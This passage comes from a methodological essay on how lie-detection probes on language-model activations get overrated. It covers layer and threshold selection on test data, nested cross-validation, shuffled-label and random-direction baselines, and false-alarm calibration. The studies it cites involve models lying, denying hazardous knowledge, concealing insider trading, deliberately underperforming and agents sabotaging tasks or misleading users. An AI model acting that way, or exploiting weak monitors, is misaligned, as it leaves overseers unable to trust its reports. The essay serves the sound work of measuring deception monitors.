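The term *R*_o − *T*_o is the part of the oracle's score due to luck, and its average is the optimistic bias. The term *T*_o − *T*_u is the real advantage of a probe that suits this kind of lie. The last term averages to zero because nobody chose *u* by its score on the test answers.

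Even the real advantage has more than one source. The universal probe was chosen using only three of the ten datasets, so the pool may have contained a better one. The preprint also describes it as the best "without using taxonomy", which seems to mean that the taxonomy pairs were excluded from the selection. If so, part of the gap comes from comparing two different pools of prompts.

The published dataset sizes allow a rough estimate of the luck. At an AUROC of 0.8, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the ten datasets an average standard error of about 0.03. With 23 equally good probes and independent noise, the expected bias would be about 0.06, which is most of the gap. But the probes are far from independent. Natarajan and colleagues correlated their scores across all test answers and found five clusters. In one of them, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks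 and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so those six amount to little more than one try. Five independent candidates would give a bias of about 0.04, and real differences in quality would lower it further. On the other hand, if many answers in a dataset come from the same template, the noise is larger than the formula assumes. My reading of these numbers would be that luck explains up to half of the 0.076 and probably not all of it, but

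 the published figures can't settle the matter.

Splitting each dataset in half would show how much of the best probe's lead over the universal probe is due to lucky selection. The builder picks the best probe for a dataset on one half of its answers, then scores that probe and the universal one on the other half. The chosen probe's drop in score between the halves estimates the effect of luck, and any lead it keeps over the universal probe is real. Repeating this over many random splits makes the result more stable, although choosing a probe on half the data is noisier than choosing on all of it.

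For the ICML version, Natarajan and colleagues ranked the probes on one half of each dataset and checked the ranking on the other. The same probe came first on both halves in 45% of cases, the winner stayed in the top three in 67%, and the rank correlation was 0.69. If all 23 probes were equally good, the same one would come first on both halves only about 4% of the time, so the differences between probes are partly real. When the winner does change, AUROC may fall very little, because so many of the probes are near-duplicates. The paper doesn't report the winner's AUROC on the second half, which is needed to work out how much of the 0.076 reflects real differences between probes and how much comes from selection.

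The synthetic experiments test choosing a probe by name rather than by score, which adds no optimistic bias. Each dataset shows one type of deception from the taxonomy, and the chosen probe is the one named after that type. It beat the default probe on 12 of 16 datasets. If each probe were equally likely to win, it would win at least 12 about 4% of the time. The chosen probe ranked in the top three on 8 of 16 datasets, compared with about three expected by chance.

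So matching by name helps, but the ICML abstract seems too strong when it suggests that the oracle's ceiling is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance. The matching probe missed the top three half the time, and the ceiling assumes the best probe every time. A synthetic dataset about white lies is also likely to resemble an instruction about white lies more closely than real lies do. For the ten existing datasets, the researchers worked out which type fitted only after they had the scores. They matched concealment to deliberate underperformance on tests, for example, and dishonesty under pressure to the MASK dataset. Writing down the expected match for each dataset first, and then scoring only that probe, would be an easy and convincing test.

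### Why held-out training data can pick a bad layer

The layer's 2.7% share reflects similar results from layers 20, 25 and 31 of one model on three datasets. It doesn't show that the choice of layer is generally unimportant, because other researchers searched the whole depth of a network and found very large differences between layers.

von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes with one of their own on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. To be fair to all of them, they applied one rule: hold out part of each probe's own training data, and use the earliest layer at which the AUROC on that part reaches its maximum. For most probes this gave a layer between 18 and 34. For two Goldowsky-Dill probes it gave layers 4 and 5. One was the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other was built from the model's "Yes" and "No" to the question of whether it was being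 deceptive.

This failure probably happens because the validation task is too easy, not because of luck. Honest and deceptive examples in the instruction data differ only in the instruction. Within a few layers, the instruction changes the activations on the tokens that follow, and a probe that detects this change will separate the held-out examples perfectly. If dozens of layers get a perfect score, the rule picks the earliest.

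von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose again for these two probes, using the role-play dialogues of Pacchiardi and colleagues, and got layers 22 and 36. They say openly that this gave the two probes an advantage. On their main test, which compares a model's normal answers with its false answers in the role of, say, a flat-earther, the instruction probe rose from 0.645 at layer 4 to 0.862 at layer 22. The yes/no probe went from 0.470 to 0.196. It had been useless at layer 5, and at layer 36 it carried plenty of information but ranked the answers backwards. A layer that is best on one kind of role-play can evidently be misleading on another.

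Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show more precisely how probes on early layers can fail. They studied truth probes, which are related to lie detectors but instead classify statements given to a model as true or false. They trained one at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of this form. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, because they misclassified nearly every sentence, true or false. This problem disappeared by the middle layers.

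Poulis and colleagues explain this with a model that Bürger and colleagues had proposed. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

*h* ≈ *h*₀ + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P,

where *t*_G is a general truth direction and *t*_P is one whose meaning flips with negation. A probe with weights *w* gives a score of

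*w*·*h* ≈ *w*·*h*₀ + τ(*w*·*t*_G + *p* *w*·*t*_P).

On affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so the two terms in the bracket are added and their effects can't be told apart. On negated statements the second term is subtracted, and if it's the larger one, the ranking reverses. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and *t*_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that *t*_G accounted for more than *t*_P. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between Paris and France but don't yet account for the "not".

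A builder who validated on additional affirmative sentences would see near-perfect scores at layer 4 and no sign of a problem. There is also no single correct layer. In the same experiments, probes for the truth of sums, or of statements that require counting cities in a list, became accurate at much later layers than probes for simple facts.

### From 0.12 to 0.94 by changing the layer

The largest layer effect on actual lies appears in Liars' Bench, on false denials of hazardous knowledge. The benchmark's own instruction-trained probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) followed the same recipe and reports AUROCs of 0.109 at layer 20, 0.967 at layer 36 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the network.

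The same change of layer ruins the probe's performance on another dataset, in which a model conceals insider trading, so the benchmark did not necessarily use the wrong layer.

| Liars' Bench dataset | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
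| Instructed Deception | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Mean | 0.682 | 0.778 |

Taking the better of the two layers for each dataset would give a mean of 0.902, which is 0.124 above layer 40 alone. That gap is larger than the 0.076 between Natarajan and colleagues' oracle and their universal probe, even though it comes from choosing between only two candidates. Hardly any of it can be sampling luck, because differences of 0.6 or more between the layers are far outside the noise for datasets of this size. The knowledge-denial set has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers, and the insider-trading set has over a thousand answers. But someone who has to choose a layer before knowing what kind of lie to expect could not achieve 0.902, so a score from oracle selection can mislead even when its optimistic bias is close to zero.

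The 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and the top 2.5% scored above 0.926. Someone who tried 80 random directions on this dataset could expect about two to score that high. When the researchers kept only answers with identical wording ("I do not know the answer."), the probe at layer 40 scored only 0.779, though this was still better than nearly all random directions. At the benchmark's threshold, which 1% of ordinary answers exceed, the probe caught none of the 139 lies at any reported layer.

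Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance because earlier work had used it, and they marked layers 36 and 44 as choices made after seeing results. One of their detectors is the direction from the average activations of honest role-played characters to those of deceptive ones. On Qwen 2.5 72B, it was near chance in the middle of the network but reached an average of 0.852 about 70% of the way through, at a layer they also marked as identified after seeing results. They acknowledge that the knowledge-denial set was development data, since they had designed new characters after seeing earlier detectors fail on it.

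They also tested different token windows with the role-play direction at layer 40. Averaging over the whole response gave a mean AUROC of 0.899 across the five Liars' Bench datasets, taking the highest-scoring token gave 0.910, and taking the first token gave 0.863. These differences are modest, in line with the tiny share that Natarajan and colleagues found. The share of lies caught at the benchmark's threshold varied much more, from 23% for the first token to 41% for the average and 55% for the highest-scoring token. A search over token windows can therefore inflate the share of lies caught more than the AUROC.

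### Better layers at the price of test data

Probe builders can choose a layer using held-out training data, which leaves every other dataset available for testing but may lead to a poor choice such as layer 4. Using a dataset with a different kind of lie usually gives a more sensible layer, but that dataset can no longer provide a fair test. Von Klinski and colleagues used the role-play dialogues to choose layers 22 and 36, so those two probes' scores on the dialogues were not fair test results. The anti-factual personas remained a fair test because they played no part in the choice.

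Liars' Bench has only seven datasets, and not all of them exist for every model. Each dataset used to choose a layer leaves one fewer kind of lie to test on, and the kinds differ so much that a single selection dataset can point to the wrong layer. If a builder had chosen between layers 20 and 40 on the insider-trading set, layer 20 would have won easily, but the probe would have ranked the knowledge denials backwards. Choosing on the knowledge denials would have favored layer 40, which performs very poorly on insider trading.

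Choosing the middle layer by convention requires no data from the current study. But the convention came from earlier searches, some on the same public datasets, so the choice isn't entirely independent of the data. Poulis and colleagues avoided the choice by reporting every layer. That works well for a study of how models represent truth, but anyone deploying a detector has to pick a layer.

A compromise is to split the outside data, choosing the layer on one part and testing on another, as Natarajan and colleagues did with their 150 answers. This removes the bias that comes from choosing and testing a layer on the same answers, but the kind of lie in the test is no longer unfamiliar, because it was used to choose the layer.

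### Tuning on the reported data

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, did not make such a split. They built datasets of true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Their main result on these datasets is that a probe trained on one type works well on the others. They chose the probe's design by searching for the highest average AUROC across types on these same five datasets.

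The researchers searched for a probe design on Llama 3.3 70B in stages. They first tried every fifth layer and kept the best five. At those layers they compared three kinds of classifier and three token rules, with and without rescaling the activations, and then they tried six strengths of regularisation. That makes roughly 70 to 110 configurations, depending on how they combined rescaling with the other choices. The best was logistic regression at layer 33 on activations averaged over the response. They describe no separate data for this tuning, so they chose the design using the same cross-type scores they report. They trained and tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation, but this doesn't correct for choosing the layer using all the folds.

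The search probably inflated the average AUROC very little. Most of the datasets have about 1,200 statements, so at an AUROC of 0.95 the standard error for one dataset is under 0.01, and the search maximised an average over all five. Even a hundred independent candidates of equal quality would add less than 0.01 to that average. The reuse of data therefore doesn't undermine the finding that probes transfer between these five types.

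The tuning matters more for the paper's main contrast. Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 both when the model lied to agree with a user and when its instructions told it to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. Ying and colleagues don't name either dataset as part of the tuning, so selection luck didn't inflate those scores. But the layer and classifier behind them were chosen to do well on other data, so the paper is comparing a tuned score with an untuned one. The difference is too large to be noise, but the choice of layer could explain some of it, as it did for the knowledge denials in Liars' Bench.

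For the smaller models, Ying and colleagues tuned only the layer and reported the best one. They used these models to compare chat models with the base models they were trained from, and found that probes for the other truth types detected agreeable lies better in the base models. The layer search should do little harm to this comparison, since both versions of each model were tuned in the same way and had the same best layer. The strength of regularisation is more worrying, because for the two pairs of Qwen models, the difference in how closely the probe directions align appeared only when the researchers raised that strength from 0.0001, the value their tuning had selected, to 1.

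## Repeating the search inside the test, and comparing it with chance

Ying and colleagues chose their probe design outside the cross-validation folds. A builder can instead use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice in each fold as part of training, without looking at that fold's test labels.

### The algorithm and what it estimates

1. Divide the labelled answers into outer folds, say five, with the same share of lies in each.
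2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Run the whole search on the other four folds, using a second, inner round of cross-validation to score every candidate, and pick the best one.
4. Refit that candidate on all four folds.
5. Score it once on the fold set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Step 3 has to include every choice that depends on the labels, from the ranking of features to the sign of the score. If the builder picked the training prompts beforehand by looking at all the answers, the nested score will still be too high.

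Write *S* for the search procedure and *S*(*D*) for the detector it produces from data *D*. Nested cross-validation estimates

E[*T*(*S*(*D*′))],

where *D*′ is a dataset the size of four outer folds and *T* is, as before, the average score on new data. The result describes a way of searching, and no particular probe. The five outer folds produce five probes, possibly from five different layers. The builder normally discards them all and runs the search once more on the full data to get a probe for actual use. That last probe never gets a test score of its own. The nested estimate is a reasonable forecast for it, and on average a slightly low one, because the last search has a quarter more data than the others had.

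An invented example shows how the two estimates can differ. A builder splits 60 answers into three outer folds and compares probes on three layers. The table gives the AUROC of each layer's probe on each fold, after training on the other two folds.

| Layer | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

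Ordinary cross-validation selects layer 30 and gives a score of 0.78. In the nested version, suppose the inner rounds on folds 2 and 3 select layer 20, which then scores only 0.66 on fold 1. With fold 2 set aside they select layer 30, which scores 0.70, and with fold 3 set aside they select layer 30 again, which scores 0.76. The nested estimate is the average of those three scores, 0.71. Layer 30 leads overall because of its 0.88 on fold 1, and the search can't use that score when fold 1 is set aside.

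The nested score could be higher than the ordinary one on another draw of 60 answers, but it is lower on average. For the 80 worthless layers and 50 answers discussed earlier, the best ordinary score averages about 0.70 and the nested score about 0.50.

### What nesting costs

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used full nesting on a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. The search covered eight layers and five strengths of regularisation, on 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco drew 50 random splits instead of using five outer folds, held out a fifth of the tasks in each split, and ran five inner folds on the rest. This required 10,000 fits for the selection and another 50 for the chosen probes. That many fits is practical because the slow step, running the language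 model to get its activations, happens only once.

The search did not always choose the same layer. It chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five layers at least twice. This variation is harmless here because the layers' cross-validated AUROCs all lay between 0.873 and 0.878, and the nested estimate was 0.881. It would matter a lot on a benchmark like Liars' Bench, where moving from layer 20 to layer 40 reverses the ranking on some datasets. In that case, a builder should publish the chosen layer and the score for each outer fold, since one search that went badly wrong may not show up in an average.

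Nesting also doesn't reduce sampling noise. With 25 lies and 25 honest answers, each of five outer folds contains five lies and five honest answers, and a useless probe's AUROC on such a fold has a standard error of 0.19. Averaging over the five folds reduces this to about 0.09, much the same as testing on all 50 answers at once. A nested AUROC of 0.80 from 50 answers is compatible with a true AUROC anywhere from roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

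Repeating the splits many times makes the average look more certain than it is. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008 around the 0.881, but this mostly reflects variation from reshuffling the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about ±0.035.

### How much optimism researchers have measured

The direct measurements come from probes for correctness and spelling, not from lie detectors. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 language models to recover properties of a word, such as its last letter. Each task had about 800 examples, and they probed 12 layers per model. For each of three folds, they used the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. Using the best layer overall instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. They note that this isn't full nesting,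 because the probes they scored on folds 2 and 3 had trained partly on fold 1.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report even smaller differences for probes that separate right answers from wrong ones on 817 questions about popular misconceptions. On Qwen2 7B, the ordinary AUROC was 0.910 and the nested one 0.905, a difference of +0.005. On GPT-2 Large, the ordinary AUROC was 0.761 and the nested one 0.788, a difference they list as −0.026. They conclude that choosing settings does not inflate their scores.

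That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Their "ordinary" figure comes from a probe restricted in advance to eight dimensions, not from the best result of a search, while the nested procedure chose the number of dimensions. Eight was a poor choice on GPT-2 Large, since elsewhere in the paper a probe with five dimensions scores 0.769 and one with eight scores 0.741. The −0.026 is therefore probably what the search gained by choosing a better number, and is little evidence about optimism. The appendix also describes a search over dimensions only, although Cho and colleagues also picked the best layer for each model.

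The figures from Acharya and colleagues are about what theory predicts. At an accuracy of 0.8, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.014. By the expected-maximum formula, the best of 12 equally good, independent layers would then look about 0.023 more accurate than it is. Correlation between layers and real differences in their quality both reduce this bias.

Optimism can also be small because the scores are already near the maximum. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on honest and dishonest instructions and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. Every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so choosing among them could add at most 0.004. On role-play scenarios in which the model either lied or told the truth, the best of the same probes scored 0.706, which left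 much more room for scores to rise.

These results don't justify larger searches. Choosing among the same 12 layers using 50 answers instead of 800 would make the standard error four times as large and raise an optimism of 0.019 to about 0.08 or more. The figure for layers also doesn't apply to searches across instruction pairs or sparse features, whose candidates may be much less alike. A builder can measure the optimism of a particular search by running that search both ways.

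### Shuffling the labels and searching again

A score of 0.60 from a large search may mean that the search found a weak signal or that it found nothing. To tell these apart, the builder needs to know what the same search achieves when there is nothing to find. The usual method is to shuffle the labels at random, which destroys any link between activations and lies, run the entire search again and write down its best score. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

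*p* = (1 + number of shuffled searches that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used 45 pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He searched 29 layers of a small Qwen model for the direction that best separated true from false on held-out pairs, and the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.938. To measure what the search would score by chance, Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs and repeated the whole search 200 times. The best layer then averaged 0.588, and 5% of the searches exceeded 0.664. None reached 0.938, so *p* is 1/201, or about 0.005.

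The 0.588 also suggests that searching the 29 layers amounts to roughly eight independent tries. With 45 true and 45 false statements, the standard error at chance is 0.061, so 0.588 is 1.4 standard errors above 0.5, about what the best of eight independent candidates would give.

Subtracting that 0.088 from 0.938 would overcorrect the score, because the bias is smaller when some layers really are better than others and when scores are near 1. The p-value doesn't measure how well the method performs. On a mixed set of 250 harder pairs, the same method scored only 0.638 and had the same p-value of 0.005.

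Many builders choose the best layer using the real labels, then shuffle the labels and refit at that layer alone. Only the real detector then benefits from a search. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, a study of machine learning on repeated measurements of the same people, shows how this distorts the test in simulations with no signal. A sound test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in about one of every 20 such datasets.

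| Candidates | False alarms, refitting only the winner | False alarms, repeating the search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

The two methods are the same when there is only one candidate, because there is nothing to select. According to *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), repeating the search raised the passing score by about 0.05.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, applies each shuffle identically to every layer before taking the maximum. Shuffling each layer separately would remove the correlation between neighbouring layers, and the null would reflect more independent tries than the search actually made. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) follows the same rule in a study of proteins, and shuffles labels only within each protein so that the shuffled task stays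 as hard as the real one. For matched lies and honest answers, the equivalent is to swap labels within pairs, as Vicidomini did.

Repeating the search on shuffled labels takes less compute than it might seem. The builder doesn't have to nest these searches, because the ordinary best score on the real labels can be compared with the ordinary best scores on shuffled ones, and the same inflation affects both. Using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, also saves compute. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so once the builder has that matrix, each shuffle takes one multiplication. *Excess Separability* (2026) estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers and 2,000 examples would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression needs a new fit for every shuffle.

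Hewitt and Liang introduced a related check, the control task, in 2019 for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity, which indicates how much of its success is more than memorisation. Ordinary shuffling would miss memorisation of this kind, because it gives the same word different labels in different places and leaves nothing to memorise. A lie-detection version could give each prompt template a random label and check whether the probe learns it.

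A detector can work and still fail to beat shuffled labels. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make this point about audits for social bias, where a weak result can come from an unbiased model or from too few examples. Likewise, on the 50 answers of the running example, a real lie detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would look no better than the best of 80 useless layers.

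### Random directions and random characters

Shuffled labels are an easy standard to beat if lies differ from honest answers in some superficial way. Al Zami and colleagues set a harder standard by scoring 1,000 random directions on the real labels. They took the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs as a band that a useful direction should exceed.

On the knowledge denials in Liars' Bench, the upper edge of this band was 0.926 for Llama 3.3 70B, whereas shuffling the labels of a fixed detector would put the edge at only about 0.55. Many random directions evidently detect the wording of a denial, which appears in most of these lies but few of the honest answers. The original role-play direction scored 0.593 on this set, which would easily pass a shuffling test but is far below the upper edge of the random band. A version with ten additional characters, some of whom falsely deny knowing things,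 reached 0.912, still below that edge.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues repeated the test on lies and honest denials that were worded identically or, for Gemma, had the same opening sentence. They also tried a "knowledge direction", which they built by writing the same denial into the model's reply to questions it could answer and to questions nobody could answer.

| AUROC with wording held fixed | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
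|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper edge of the random band | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| Best role-play direction | 0.721 | 0.550 | 0.784 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |

The role-play directions failed on Llama and Qwen and only reached the edge of the chance band on Gemma, but one of them scored above it on Mistral. The knowledge direction scored above the band on every model except Gemma, where the test had just 34 lies, too few to conclude much. On the models trained to conceal the user's gender, the knowledge direction passed on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but fell well short on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

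Even with the wording fixed, the band on Llama is much wider than sampling noise would make it. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and random directions can presumably pick up the topic. Scoring above the band shows that a direction is unusually good at separating these two groups of answers, but not that it separates them by honesty. The band is also a null for one direction at one layer, so a builder who picks the best of several layers should do the same for each random direction.

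Random directions are also a weak null because nobody would build a detector that way. Al Zami and colleagues therefore drew 35 characters at random from a published collection, put them through the same role-play pipeline and split them into arbitrary "deceptive" and "honest" groups. They compared their expanded role-play direction with the directions from 99 such splits, on six tests they had fixed beforehand.

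On a held-out set of Llama's own lies, the arbitrary splits had a median AUROC of 0.804, so a builder who took 0.5 as the baseline would have overrated an arbitrary contrast between characters. The real direction scored 0.977 on the same set, above the arbitrary splits' 97.5th percentile of 0.955. It also passed three other tests, which covered transfer between datasets and average performance.

It failed two. On the knowledge denials, it scored 0.912, below the random characters' 97.5th percentile of 0.938. It also failed the test of the ten additional characters, which had raised the average AUROC over five datasets by 0.101, because about one in six random expansions of the same size did as well. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made this gain look like a result of the new characters' design. However, all the splits came from a single draw of 35 characters, so a different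 draw might have given a somewhat different null.

### When cross-validation makes a detector look worse

Builders with few examples often don't want to set a fifth of them aside. They can instead use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they train on all the answers but one, score the one left out, repeat this for every answer, and calculate a single AUROC from the pooled scores. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this method can make the AUROC far lower than its true value.

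In the example with 25 lies and 25 honest answers, 24 of the 49 training answers (49.0%) are lies when the builder leaves out a lie, and 25 of 49 (51.0%) are lies when the builder leaves out an honest answer. A probe that has learned nothing predicts the share of lies in its training data, so it gives every lie a score of 0.490 and every honest answer 0.510. The pooled scores therefore rank every honest answer above every lie, which gives an AUROC of 0.

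Real probes only partly fall back on the training average, though they do so more under heavy regularisation. In simulations with random features and labels, where a fair estimate is 0.5, Austin and colleagues found that regularised logistic regression averaged 0.23. It scored 0 with the strongest penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. A builder who tunes the penalty by leaving out one example at a time will therefore tend to choose one that is too weak. Nesting the search does not help if the outer loop still leaves out one example at a time.

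The effect is smaller when the signal is strong. Correcting it in four analyses based on published medical studies raised the AUROC by between 0.005 and 0.021. But correcting it on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 examples, raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Many lie-detection test sets have about 50 examples, and an error of 0.07 is as large as some of the optimistic biases described above.

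Austin and colleagues correct the problem by dropping one random training example with the opposite label each time, so that every training set has the same balance. They warn against rescaling the scores afterwards, because for some classifiers this produced AUROCs above 0.8 on random data. If the lies and honest answers are matched, leaving out a whole pair at a time is a simpler remedy. Folds with unequal shares of lies cause a milder form of the same error, which the builder can avoid by calculating the AUROC separately within each fold, so that it compares only scores from the same probe.

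## Thresholds and score directions chosen on the test data

A nested search gives a fair AUROC, but flagging lies also requires choosing a threshold and deciding whether high or low scores mean lying. Builders who use the test labels to make these choices inflate their results again.

### What AUROC leaves out

Let *C*(*f*) be the share of lies that a detector catches when its threshold lets through a share *f* of false alarms. AUROC is the average of *C*(*f*) over all false-alarm rates:

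AUROC = ∫₀¹ *C*(*f*) d*f*.

AUROC averages the share of lies caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01. A detector could catch no lies at a 1% false-alarm rate and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors can come fairly close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and had a language model judge whether the agents' reports misled the user. They then replayed runs by Gemini through a smaller open model and trained a probe on that model's activations to recognise outright false claims. On 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 19% of the false claims at a 1% false-alarm rate, 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

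Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ widely in balanced accuracy at their thresholds. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, their "did you lie?" probe and their Goldowsky-Dill probe both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe 0.52. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.68, so the "did you lie?" probe's threshold was close to the best one.

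The choice of metric can also affect comparisons between methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on agents sabotaging a task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the sabotage than a text-reading monitor did. The two methods were closer by AUROC, with the probes ahead on only two of the three largest models.

### The best threshold on fifty answers

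Write *F*_L(*c*) and *F*_H(*c*) for the shares of lies and honest answers that score at or below a threshold *c*. Balanced accuracy at that threshold is

½[1 − *F*_L(*c*) + *F*_H(*c*)] = ½ + ½[*F*_H(*c*) − *F*_L(*c*)].

The best threshold is where the gap between the two curves is widest. The size of that gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Even when both samples do come from the same distribution, the gap in a finite sample is almost always above zero somewhere, and a builder who searches for the best threshold will find that gap.

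For a useless detector and large samples, the expected widest gap between the fractions of lies and honest answers scoring above a threshold is √(π/(8*m*)) if the builder fixes the sign of the score in advance, and √(π/2) ln 2/√*m* if the builder can also choose the sign. Here *m* = *n*_L*n*_H/(*n*_L + *n*_H), where *n*_L and *n*_H are the numbers of lies and honest answers. With 25 of each, *m* is 12.5 and the expected gaps are 0.18 and 0.25. The expected best balanced accuracies are therefore 0.59 and 0.62, although the detector's true balanced accuracy is 0.5.

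These approximations are slightly too high for such a small sample. A useless detector is equally likely to put the 50 answers in any order, so the exact averages follow from counting the orders. With *n* answers of each kind and a fixed sign, the expected gap is

[4^*n*/C(2*n*, *n*) − 1]/(2*n*),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. For *n* = 25 this gives a balanced accuracy of 0.58, and the corresponding count with a free sign gives 0.61. With 250 of each, the figures are 0.53 and 0.54. A builder who also picks the best of 80 independent useless layers, each at its own best threshold, can expect about 0.71 on the 50 answers.

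The inflation is smaller for detectors that work, but it doesn't disappear. Medical researchers have the same problem when choosing a cutoff for a blood test, usually by maximising the Youden index, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In simulations for *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020), the true index was 0.2, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Choosing the best cutoff on 50 healthy and 50 diseased cases overstated the index by 40% on average, which raises the balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64. With 200 of each, the overstatement was still 18%. An estimator that assumes a smooth ratio between the two score distributions overstated the index by only 4% with 50 of each, but anyone using it for a lie detector would have to check that assumption.

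Choosing a cutoff on the test data can also distort the results for one group much more than for the other. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew many small samples from a large database and chose the best cutoff in each. The share of depressed participants correctly identified was 6.4 percentage points too high in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points too high in samples of 1,000. The share of healthy participants correctly identified was off by less than a point. Presumably there were fewer depressed participants, so chance affected their results more. Lie-detection test sets with few lies should have the same problem.

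### How many honest answers a 1% threshold needs

A builder who wants few false alarms might collect 100 honest answers and set the threshold at the highest score. None of the 100 would then trigger an alarm, but the false-alarm rate on new honest answers could be well above zero. That rate exceeds *x* only if all 100 answers missed the top fraction *x* of honest scores, which has probability (1 − *x*)^100. The rate therefore lies between 0.03% and 3.6% in 95% of cases, and it exceeds 1% in 37% of all cases.

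Catch rates can change quickly within that range. The AgentDecept probe caught three times as many false claims at a 2% false positive rate as at 1%, so two builders who each used 100 honest examples could report very different catch rates for the same probe.

To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the builder needs enough honest answers, *n*, for 0.99^*n* to fall below 0.05, which takes 299. Testing a threshold that is already fixed also takes 299 new honest answers, none of which triggers an alarm. If one does, the builder needs 473 in total, with no other alarms. A ceiling of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an alarm. All these figures assume independent answers, so a few hundred variations on ten templates would not be enough.

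The builder also has to decide whether to count false alarms per turn or per run. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on single neutral turns but counted detections over whole runs, which averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. An honest run has many chances to set off an alarm, so the false-alarm rate per run may be higher than the rate per turn.

A mismatch of this kind changed a well-known result. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they could reproduce its catch rate of 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate on role-play dialogues only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled from the calibration answers, but the probe scored each answer by averaging over its tokens. Setting the threshold on those averages instead lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. The drop is a little surprising,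 because single-token scores usually vary more than averages, which would make the original threshold the stricter one. Some short answers may have had high averages, which would raise the corrected threshold because short answers add few tokens to the pool but count as much as long ones when each answer has one score.

### Ordinary chat or the same scenario

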